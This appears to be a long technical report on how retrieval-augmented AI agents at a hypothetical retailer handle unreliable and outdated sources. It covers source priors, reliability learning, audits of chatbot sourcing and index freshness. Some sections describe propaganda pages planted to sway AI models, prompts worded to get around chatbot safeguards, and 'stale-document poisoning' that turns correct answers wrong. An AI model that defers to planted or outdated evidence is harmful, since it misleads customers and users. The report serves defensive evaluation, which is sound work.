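The software first retrieves three times as many documents as it will pass to the model. To pass on five, for example, it scores fifteen and keeps the best five. If it retrieved only five, the priors could change their order but not which ones reached the model.

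| Source type | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose the buyers ask how customers should dispose of old headphones. A chatty blog post matches the question more closely than the government's guidance, but the priors rank the guidance first. Now suppose the government changed the rule last month, and the index still holds the old government page alongside a news report that correctly describes the change.

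| Case | Page | Similarity × prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule unchanged | Blog | 0.84 × 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Rule unchanged | Government page | 0.70 × 0.90 | **0.63** |
| Rule changed | News report, correct | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Rule changed | Government page, outdated | 0.80 × 0.90 | **0.72** |

The second result is wrong. Priors this far apart work almost like strict tiers. The news report would need a similarity above 0.96 to win, so better wording would hardly help. In the first case, no blog could win, because it would need a similarity of 1.26 and the maximum is 1.

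The method would not have helped the refund agent either. Both returns pages came from the retailer, so the method would have given them the same prior, and the old page would still have ranked above the newer one whatever that prior was. The ranking has to account for dates separately.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried the method on 120 health documents and ten questions. They wrote ten of the documents to be misleading and labelled them as user-generated or AI-generated. The number of relevant documents in the top five results for each question, 50 results in all, rose from 24 to 36. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even if it was incorrect. Since a prior contains no information about topic, some of this gain probably reflects which types of source happened to cover the test topics in this collection.

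The priors only slightly reduced the number of misleading documents, from 16 of the 50 places under similarity alone to 14. The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two, and every question still had at least one misleading document in its top five.

A sensitivity analysis on four of the questions varied the spread of the priors. Ranking by similarity alone filled 10 of the 20 available places with relevant documents. A spread of 0.25 raised this to 11, while the original spread of 0.65 and a wider one of 0.89 both gave 16. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon conclude that their choice of values isn't fragile. The analysis supports the size of the spread but does not test whether the types are in the right order.

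They acknowledge that the priors are assumptions, which is the main weakness. They did not learn the values from data or check them against any independent measure of credibility, and they call the results exploratory. The main advantage of such a table is that anyone at the retailer can read it and object to a number. Someone might object that a single prior for "government" ignores the subject being discussed. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, although a newspaper would usually rank above an individual.

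### Learning reliability from feedback

The alternative to assuming reliability is to learn it from results. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, designed a system for searching collections that belong to different owners. Each source i has a reliability score R, which starts at 10 and changes when the system uses document d from that source:

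Rᵢ ← Rᵢ + f(d) if the answer was correct

Rᵢ ← Rᵢ − f(d) if the answer was incorrect

The quantity f(d) estimates how much the document contributed to the answer. One way to calculate it is to leave out different sentences and measure how much the answer changes. If f(d) is 0.5, one correct answer raises a new source's score from 10 to 10.5. The system then blends reliability with the usual ranking score:

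final score = (1 − α) × reranker's score + α × σ(Rᵢ)

Here σ rescales reliability to between 0 and 1, and α sets how much weight reliability gets. The system protects the scores from tampering by keeping them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single owner can alter, but the feedback behind them can still be wrong.

Lu and colleagues simulated six sources by corrupting Wikipedia documents to different degrees, from not at all to completely. After 500 warm-up questions, their system answered 42.7% of questions correctly with a small Llama model. An ordinary system answered 30.6% correctly with the same sources and 44.2% with clean ones. In tests with a larger model, the cleanest source's share of the documents used rose from about 40% to more than 80%.

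The gains were much smaller when the sources held different documents. The small model's accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 30.6%, because the system sometimes picked irrelevant documents from a reliable source. Ranking by reliability alone also did poorly, at about 34%, even when every source covered the same subjects. Lu and colleagues suggest that a future version could decide for each question whether to apply the reliability scores. They also don't know how many questions a system needs before its scores stabilize.

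Their test questions had known answers. A retailer may have only its customers' reactions, and customers do not always prefer the correct answer. If customers approve of an answer with probability p, the source's score changes on average by

p × f(d) − (1 − p) × f(d) = (2p − 1) × f(d)

Suppose the retailer treats each returns page as a source and f(d) is 0.5. If 80% of customers approve of the answer "60 days" and 40% approve of "30 days", then after 100 answers from each page, the outdated page's score will have risen from 10 to 40 and the correct page's score will have fallen to zero. The system would then favor the outdated policy because customers like it.

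The update rule can also lower a good source's rating because of the model's mistakes. About a quarter of the errors that Leung and colleagues traced arose when the model wrote its answer, and in those cases the documents may have been fine. A low rating can also keep a source from being re-rated. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried updating their priors after each question, but the four lowest-rated source types never reached the top five, so their priors never changed.

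The retailer can learn more safely from a sample of answers that staff have checked than from customer ratings. A falling score then gives the source's owner a useful reason to review the source and decide whether to change its grade.

### Preferences the model already has

Even if an organisation sets no weights, the model may favour some sources by name. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models as they searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and rotated each list so that an item's position could not explain the model's choice. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. For example, all 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer.

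These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, agents chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were the other way round, they did so 2% of the time. For pairs of sites with no clear preference either way, the figure was 19%. (All three are medians across models and types of search.)

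The items might have differed in ways the requirements didn't capture, so the researchers also swapped the site labels and left the text unchanged. In shopping searches, a favoured site's label alone raised the rate at which agents chose the same product by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model.

Another experiment, with invented shops, shows one way such a preference can arise. Song and colleagues trained three small models to pick the better of two products, and one shop sold the better product in 80% of the training pairs. The models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. When each shop had sold the better product equally often in training, the models showed almost no preference.

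Missing information made the preference stronger. When a page gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products made agents choose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that a web address had no relation to price changed almost nothing. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which tested 12 models from six providers, similarly found that source preferences persisted when prompts told the models to avoid them.

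The battery research agent could therefore give extra weight to a famous magazine even after the retailer's software has graded the sources. To counter this, the software could apply the grades first, hide the sources' names while the model compares the passages, and restore the names for the citations. This would help only in part, since in Song and colleagues' tests, hiding names and addresses narrowed the gap between favoured and avoided sites by about 12 points but did not close it.

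### Audits of sourcing in AI answers

In the largest public audit of AI assistants discussed here, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants answered in 14 languages in May and June 2025. The journalists assessed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, ahead of accuracy at 20%.

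The 31% average falls to about 18% without Gemini. EBU reports significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The questions began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often claimed to have done so without giving a link to prove it. The study suggests that the request may have prompted this behaviour, in which case ordinary users would see less of it.

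The journalists were also judging mainly whether the cited source supported the answer, whereas Einarsson and colleagues' reviewers were judging the quality of the source itself when they flagged sources in 35% of web answers. The broadcasters did comment on quality as well. Finland's Yle complained that assistants presented personal blogs and social media posts alongside established news organisations with no sign that some were more credible.

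The assistants have changed a good deal since mid-2025. In the BBC's own assessments, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between its two rounds of testing. But the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a harsher test, asking leading chatbots about ten false claims that are spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated the false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026.

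Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard worded each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards would word it. The results are therefore not error rates for ordinary questions. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so the best two scores in August 2025, which The Decoder gives as 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, correspond to three and five bad answers.

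The doubling is also less bad than it sounds, because chatbots stopped refusing to answer. They refused 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, according to the NewsGuard text in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The share of prompts that got a reply without the falsehood must therefore have risen from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the share with the falsehood still rose from 26% to 35%.

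Results from August 2026 are mixed. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025 (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, as Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published corrections. Publishing a good source is evidently not enough if the agent fails to find it or gives it too little weight.

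### Planted and machine-written pages

Some publishers of false stories now write partly for AI systems. The Decoder describes Russian propaganda networks that target AI models, and NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more since propagandists began using generative AI. Mass-produced text is a particular problem because of the repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found. A hundred new pages with the same claim could sway a model even if one page would not.

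A defender should therefore give little weight to how many times a claim is repeated. The research agent's software can treat sites with the same owner or near-identical text as one source, and limit how many passages from each source reach the model. It can give unknown sites a low grade until a person has reviewed them. Follower counts and circulation figures should not raise a grade, since publishers can inflate them. Schuster and colleagues found that models already favour sources with higher figures.

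The software should also determine a page's source type from its verified web address, never from the page's description of itself. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's tests, misleading documents were harder to keep out when they were labeled as a more reliable type.

Their prior of 0.30 for AI-generated text gives sites a reason to hide their use of AI, because a blog that labels its AI-written posts would score 0.30 and one that doesn't would score 0.50. Many honest organisations also use AI to draft pages that their staff then check. If the manufacturer's engineers have approved a battery notice, it makes little difference who or what wrote the first draft. Grading a page by who checked it and who will correct it if it is wrong is more useful.

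Grades reduce the influence of bad pages but don't remove it, since misleading health documents still reached the top five. The remaining influence may be acceptable for the buyers' research, where a person reads the answer and can see the sources. The refund agent should use only its register, because a planted page with even a small weight could lead it to pay out money.

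## Testing what a model does with outdated evidence

A source register and a grading scheme reduce the number of bad pages that reach a model, but neither stops an old page that nobody has marked as old. The retailer can test how its model handles such a page before launch by asking the same questions several times and changing only the pages it supplies.

### One question, four sets of evidence

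For each rule that has changed, the tester needs the current document and the one it replaced. The tester asks the model the same question with neither document, with each one alone, and with both. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) uses a similar design at PayPal to test how models treat stored notes. In one scenario, a model has to choose a meeting room, and its notes list the right room, the wrong room, both or neither.

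Suppose the retailer writes 100 questions about purchases made since 1 June, each on a rule that changed on that date. The results might look like this:

| Pages given to the model | Current rule | Old rule | Declined, or another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 5 | 87 |
| Current page | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Old page | 3 | 88 | 9 |
| Both | 73 | 22 | 5 |

When the model is given neither page, it should decline to answer, because it can't know a private policy from its training. The eight correct answers in that row are lucky guesses.

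The rate to watch is how often the old page turns a right answer wrong:

flip rate = answers right without the old page but wrong with it / answers right without the old page

Suppose the model answered 94 questions correctly from the current page, and 71 of those answers stayed right when it saw both pages. The other 23 became wrong, so the flip rate is 23/94, or 24%. Accuracy fell by only 21 points, from 94% to 73%, because two wrong answers became right. With so few questions, the true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, so the retailer shouldn't choose between two models based on a difference of a few points.

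*Stale-Document Poisoning* calculates its rate from the questions that a model answers correctly without a document. This suits public facts such as medical guidance, which a model may know from training. For the retailer's own rules, it would leave only the eight questions that the model guessed correctly, so the answers from the current page are a better baseline.

The retailer should also include test questions about purchases made before 1 June, which the old rule still covers. Otherwise a model that always follows the newer page would get a perfect score and then turn away the customer who bought headphones on 20 May.

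Automated scoring can misgrade answers. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, a study of agents' stored memory, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) found that their scoring program marked "goalie" wrong because the reference answer was "goaltender". It also accepted the outdated answer "rugby union" because it contained the correct answer, "rugby". A similar program could misgrade a refund agent that wrote "It used to be 60 days, but now it's 30". Hu and Ramachandran avoid the problem by having the model choose one action from a fixed list, which they rotate so that an option's position can't affect the score. A refund agent could choose to pay, refuse or pass the case to staff.

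### Correct answers that turn wrong

*Stale-Document Poisoning*, published in September 2026, covers 317 cases in which an official recommendation or rule was reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. The researchers wrote each old and new rule as a one-line document with a year. They asked each question about these cases first without a document and then with the outdated one, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

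The best-known figures come from testing two small models, Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 7B (7 billion), on the medical questions. When the prompt only presented the outdated line, 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's became wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Each percentage is based on just over 50 questions, but the direction is clear because, for each model, the added instruction turned 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

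Larger models were not consistently safer. These are the flip rates when the prompt told the models to follow the document:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Platform policy is the most similar of the four subjects to a returns policy. Its figures are the least certain, because the automatic judge matched human labels on 84% of a sample of policy answers, compared with 94% to 96% in the other subjects.

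The same models used current documents very well but were poor at recognizing outdated ones. When the researchers supplied the up-to-date medical line instead, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly, and they corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had gotten wrong without the document.

Being able to answer correctly without documents gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 limited protection against outdated evidence. When the researchers tested it in late June 2026, it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated line. It did much better in other fields, losing 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The researchers treat these smaller samples as stress tests, not as estimates of how common the problem is.

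GPT-5.5 probably received the study's standard prompt, which described the outdated line as "most current" and instructed the model to prefer it to its own knowledge. If so, the medical result reflects less badly on the model, which was partly following instructions. However, companies often give their agents similar instructions, such as to answer only from the documents, to prevent invented answers. The retailer can't drop such an instruction because its agent has no other way to learn the return window, so it should run its test with the exact prompt it plans to use.

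In a separate comparison, the study had 12 models answer medical questions without any documents, to show whether they knew about recent changes. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and MedGemma. The poisoning result does not cover all 12. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, correctly answered every question about changes that were years old and 87% of those about recent ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

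### Dates and the end of validity

A natural remedy is to put a date on every document and let the model work out which ones are too old. The study tested this with 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old rule stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document twice. The question's date fell before the change in one version and after it in the other, and everything else stayed the same. The researchers measured how far the model's answers changed:

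gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has lapsed

A perfect model scores 1, because it gives the old answer every time while the document is valid and never afterwards. If the refund agent answered "60 days" for 90% of purchases from before 1 June and 80% of later ones, it would score only 0.1. A model that always follows the same page scores 0, whichever page that is.

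| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given only dates, the two large models switched from the old answer to the current one in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt also stated when the old rule ended, they switched in nearly all cases. The small models improved much less.

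*Stale-Document Poisoning* concludes that capable models can apply a validity rule but don't reliably infer one from dates. This conclusion is slightly too harsh, because a document from 2019 may still be in force, and its date doesn't show whether anyone has replaced it. The models could only have filled that gap from their own knowledge, so part of the low score reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning. Either way, someone has to write down when the old rule ends. For example, if the old returns page stated that it covers purchases before 1 June, the refund agent could compare that date with the purchase date.

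Experiments inside the two large models support this reading. The researchers copied the model's internal activity for the question's date from a prompt in which the document was still valid into an otherwise identical prompt in which the document had lapsed. This transferred the preference for the old answer almost completely, while copying the activity for the document's own date had hardly any effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check numbers against a threshold. The models therefore seem to handle validity as a simple comparison, although this analysis used at most 20 cases per model, all chosen because the model already behaved as expected.

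How a model labels a document is a poor guide to how the model will use it. When asked to label the medical documents, Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate test, outdated documents led it to wrong answers on 35 of 53 questions that it could answer correctly without them. The retailer should count the refunds its agent would pay, regardless of how the agent labels a page's age.

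Wrong dates can do more harm than missing ones. Hu and Ramachandran gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters a current calendar entry and an outdated note. The largest model never followed a plain outdated note. When the researchers made the note look newer and more plausible, the largest model followed it every time and the smallest did so 63% of the time. Dating the note one day after the calendar entry produced most of the effect. The larger models were easier to mislead with a false date because they read the dates correctly.

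This could easily happen to the retailer. If the web team corrected a typing error on the old returns page in July, the page might show a later date than the policy that replaced it. The test set should include a few old pages with recent "last updated" dates.

### Reranking by date

Software can also use dates before the model sees anything. The researchers behind *Stale-Document Poisoning* tested a reranker that rescores the four closest matches to a question:

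score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text has explicit wording about replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Suppose the retailer's index spans ten years and the old returns page is three years older than the new one, so the old page has a recency of 0.7. The similarity scores are still 0.84 and 0.79.

| Case | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
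| Correct dates | 0.42 + 0.35 = 0.77 | 0.395 + 0.5 = **0.895** |
| Old page re-dated after a small correction | 0.42 + 0.5 = **0.92** | 0.395 + 0.5 = 0.895 |
| As above, but the new page states that it replaces the old one | 0.42 + 0.5 = 0.92 | 0.395 + 0.5 + 0.1 = **0.995** |

The model favors the new page in the first case, the old page in the second because of the false date, and the new page again once that page includes the name of the one it replaces. This assumes the new page is among the four closest matches, which it might not have been in the original refund error.

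In the study, each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, reranking lowered the share of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. The improvement was useful but modest, as GPT-4o still answered 61% of the legal questions wrongly, down from 70%. The reranker made little difference without dates, and it never selected the current document when the dates were incorrect.

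Favouring recent pages can also hide correct ones. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from changes to Wikipedia articles, added an age penalty to its search engine. The share of searches with an outdated article in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. Systems that remove old facts avoid this trade-off, provided they can tell which facts to remove.

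### When the model sees both versions

Ouyang and colleagues used 10,000 questions to test whether models choose the newer version of a passage when they are given both it and an outdated one. They gave the models the current date and the date each passage last changed, and told them to prefer the most recent information.

The comparison shows that the harm comes from the outdated passage and not simply from extra text. Given the current passage and six others on a similar subject that didn't contain the answer, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 92.6% of the time and wrongly 4.6%, and otherwise said it was unsure. When an outdated passage replaced one of the six, correct answers fell to 79.8% and wrong ones rose to 15.9%. Qwen 2.5 7B's correct answers fell from 74.9% to 54.3%.

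The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order depended on the model. Given only one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the current passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 42% of the time when the current passage came first and 70% when it came last. The retailer should therefore test both orders, and repeat the test if it changes models, because the order that worked best before could make the new model less accurate.

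The models tested were from 2024, and the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that real outdated information is more varied. An old returns page, a confirmation email and a staff note may each give the 60-day rule in different words. The different wording could make the error harder to spot, or the repetition could make it more convincing.

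Poikarayil and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the experiment in October 2026. They gave two Qwen models four short numbered statements for each of 74 questions and explained that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones. When the four consisted of the latest fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete fact, and accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3 14B. All 50 errors across the two models repeated the obsolete fact.

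Much of the drop may come from the test material. The "updates" in this benchmark are invented, and many contradict what the models learned in training. One replaces Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the "obsolete" answer is the true one. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of an old statement from the effect of familiar knowledge. Models have no such familiarity with one particular shop's 60-day return window, so the retailer might see fewer errors.

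Retrieving more passages to be sure of including the right one may make that passage harder for the model to use. When the researchers increased the evidence from about 4 statements to about 34, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy over 100 questions dropped from 45% to 32%, although the latest fact was present every time.

For agents with stored memory, outdated evidence also includes conclusions they drew from a fact before it changed. Suppose the refund agent once noted that a customer could return the headphones until 9 August, 60 days after purchase. Correcting the policy page would leave that note in place. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions. After the original fact was corrected, accuracy was 90.7% with the old conclusion still in memory and 99.6% without it. Replacing the old conclusion with an unrelated one of the same form and length gave 99.1%,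 so the content of the old conclusion caused the errors.

An agent may also answer correctly but then act on different information, or ignore the update. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that use tools. In its hardest tasks, one memory system retrieved the latest value in 55 runs, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

### Near-identical records

Business archives contain many documents that differ only in a date and a few figures. Seekr, an AI company, used US Treasury financial statements to test how models handle such documents, as Sugue (2026) reported in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*. The company asked two models 80 questions under three conditions.

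| Documents available | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Search across all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The drop between the first two rows is eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen, which is weak evidence for a precise rate. The drop in the last row is far larger, and according to Sugue's report, most of it came from the search selecting the wrong statement. This is a company's own study, and both models are well behind current ones.

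A statement for 2019 also remains correct for 2019, so the older statements were not strictly outdated. The model had to match the year in the question to the year of the record. The test therefore represents the refund problem well, because each returns page is right for some purchases and wrong for others.

Other evidence also suggests that search is the larger source of error in realistic collections. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots answering questions about the news, sorted 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories, two of which covered more than 70% of the errors. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article on the audit, the most common cause was a failure to retrieve suitable information, at 38.8%, followed by retrieving sources on the right subject whose details didn't answer the question. The audit wasn't designed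 to isolate outdated pages, so it can't show how many of these errors involved them.

A laboratory flip rate therefore has to be combined with how often the old page actually turns up. The retailer can estimate this by running its search on real customer questions before launch. Suppose that for every 1,000 questions about a changed rule, the model receives only the old page in 100 cases and both pages in 400. Using the results from the four-way test, the agent would give the old rule in:

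100 × 0.88 + 400 × 0.22 = 88 + 88 = 176 cases

A model that never confused the two pages would avoid the second 88 errors but still make the first 88. If the search always found the current page as well, the first 88 would fall to about 22. The retailer can use a calculation like this to decide whether to prioritize a better model or a better index.

### Newer models

None of these experiments gave the newest models paired current and outdated documents, so whether the flip rates apply to them is partly a matter of judgement. Two results give reason to expect newer models to do better when they can see both versions. Qwen3 14B resisted obsolete facts much better than Qwen 2.5 7B. *Supersede* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed during long conversations. When the whole conversation was visible, GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1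 mini.

GPT-5.4's score fell to 77% when it had to rely on a short memory that it updated during the conversation. Many errors occurred because the new fact had dropped out of the memory or had never replaced the old one. A stronger model reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Hu and Ramachandran also cite STALE, a 2026 benchmark with 400 scenarios about memories that are no longer valid, on which the best model scored only 55.2%.

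The newest models still make many mistakes in realistic archives, though not necessarily by relying on outdated evidence. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents had to find and report a single figure from scanned Treasury records. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%. Most failures were wrong numbers, often off by one digit, which suggests misreading more than reliance on an old record. Agents also tended to report the printed figure even when their own check contradicted it, which resembles the deference in the poisoning study.

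GPT-5.5 had heavy losses in medicine but few in platform policy, so the retailer can't safely assume either outcome for its own documents. The four-way test is easy enough to repeat whenever the retailer changes the model or the prompt.

If only the old page is in view, as in the original refund error, even a very capable model needs a reason to doubt it. Given a reason, a stronger model might search again or ask staff before paying.

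## Setting freshness limits and keeping the index current

The refund agent's source register still needs freshness limits, which set the maximum age for each source. Each source needs more than one limit because information can become outdated in two places. The document may not reflect changes in the facts, and the index, which is the agent's searchable copy, may not reflect changes to the document.

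Suppose the 30-day window takes effect on 1 June, the web team corrects the returns page on 4 June, and the index copies the correction on 11 June. The source lags by three days and the index by another seven, so the agent gives the old rule for ten days.

In the original refund error, the index may not have lagged at all. The old page was still on the website, so re-indexing every minute would have copied it again every minute. Each control reduces only one of the delays:

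| Control | Delay it reduces | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled re-indexing | Index behind source | Copies changes at set times |
| Change notifications | Index behind source | Trigger a copy soon after a change |
| Deletion handling | Index behind source | Removes the copy when the original goes |
| Named owner | Source behind the world | Corrects the document when the facts change |
| Review date | Source behind the world | Prompts the owner to check a page nobody has touched |
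| Expiry date | Source behind the world | Withdraws a page nobody has renewed |

### How often a copy is out of date

Search engines have long had to keep copies of pages that other people change without telling them. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how current such copies are on average. They assume that each original changes at random, at an average rate r. If software refreshed a copy t days ago, the chance that the original has stayed the same since then is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the time T between refreshes gives the share of copies that are current:

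current share = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

outdated share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

Here rT is the average number of changes between two refreshes. The formula gives these results for a returns policy and a price:

| Item | Average time between changes | Refresh | rT | Outdated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | 180 days | Weekly | 0.039 | 1.9% |
| Returns policy | 180 days | Daily | 0.006 | 0.3% |
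| Price | 1 day | Weekly | 7 | 86% |
| Price | 1 day | Daily | 1 | 37% |
| Price | 1 day | Hourly | 0.042 | 2% |

If a price is refreshed as often as it changes on average, the indexed copy is still wrong more than a third of the time, because some changes come just after a refresh. When rT, the average number of changes between refreshes, is small, the copy is outdated for a share of the time roughly equal to rT/2, so refreshing twice as often halves that share.

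The formula assumes that changes are independent of each other and arrive at a steady rate. It also assumes that refreshes come at equal intervals, take no time and never fail. To test the first assumption, Cho and Garcia-Molina visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes fitted the model well. But daily visits over four months provide little information about pages that change many times a day or pages that hardly ever change, such as a returns policy that changes every 180 days.

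Real changes also cluster at certain times. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental* cites a finding by Brewington and Cybenko that most web pages change during US working hours. If the retailer changes a price at 9 a.m. every day and refreshes the index at midnight, the indexed price is wrong for 15 hours a day. Moving the refresh to 9:05 a.m. would cut that to five minutes a day.

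Errors can also cluster in a way that an average doesn't show. With a weekly refresh, the returns policy in the index is right for months and then wrong for an average of three and a half days after a change. If customers ask about the return window 200 times a day, the agent will answer about 700 questions from the old policy. The retailer can avoid nearly all of these errors by scheduling a refresh for when the policy changes, since it knows the date in advance. The formula is more useful for unannounced changes.

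### When to stop copying

The formula can also show how often to refresh. To keep the outdated share below a chosen limit ε, the refresh interval must be no longer than about

T = 2ε / r

A limit of 1% allows 3.6 days between refreshes for the returns policy but 29 minutes for the price. A limit of 0.1% means refreshing the price every three minutes, or about 500 times a day.

The alternative is to query the system of record each time a customer asks. This takes one lookup per question, so if a lookup costs about as much as a refresh, the live query is cheaper when

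questions per day < r / (2ε)

If customers ask for the price of a pair of headphones 40 times a day, looking it up each time replaces 500 daily refreshes with 40 lookups and avoids index lag. The returns policy would need 200 lookups a day but only about one refresh every four days at the 1% limit, so it makes sense to keep a copy in the index. The retailer might still pay extra for live lookups where a single outdated value would be expensive.

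Values that change quickly are also hard to keep current when many items share a limited number of refreshes. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated the best schedule for five items that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five refreshes a day in total. The first four items should get between 1.14 and 1.36 refreshes each, and the fastest should get none. A refreshed copy of the fastest item is soon out of date, while the same refresh would keep a slower item current for longer. A search engine can accept this, but a shop can't leave its fastest-changing prices permanently wrong, so it should take them out of the index.

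AWS's guidance for agent developers, *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information*, similarly treats cached copies as insufficient for prices, inventory and system status. It recommends giving the agent tools that fetch these values from the authoritative source.

Agents can also search current documents directly, without an index. *LENS* (2026) tested this by doubling a collection of Wikipedia articles from about 5,400 to 10,800 and asking 125 questions about the new material. A system that combined keyword and embedding search answered 42.4% of them correctly with an up-to-date index and 13.6% with the old one. The accuracy of two agents that searched the files themselves barely changed, staying around 70%. Without any documents, the same model answered 35.2% of a larger set of questions correctly, so using the old index may have been worse than retrieving nothing.

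This experiment covers documents missing from an index, a more extreme fault than an outdated paragraph. Direct search also became much less useful in a larger collection. On all of Wikipedia, both agents scored only four to five percentage points above the model without documents. A retailer with a few hundred policy pages is closer in size to the smaller test.

### Refreshing what remains

A scheduled refresh is the simplest method for documents that stay in the index. *OpenTableRAG* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from a company's financial tables, about half of which change every day. Its developers refresh the index of cell values at midnight, when traffic is low, and update the index of table and column descriptions only when a description changes. This keeps the descriptions current, but a cell value that changes in the morning can stay wrong in the index until midnight.

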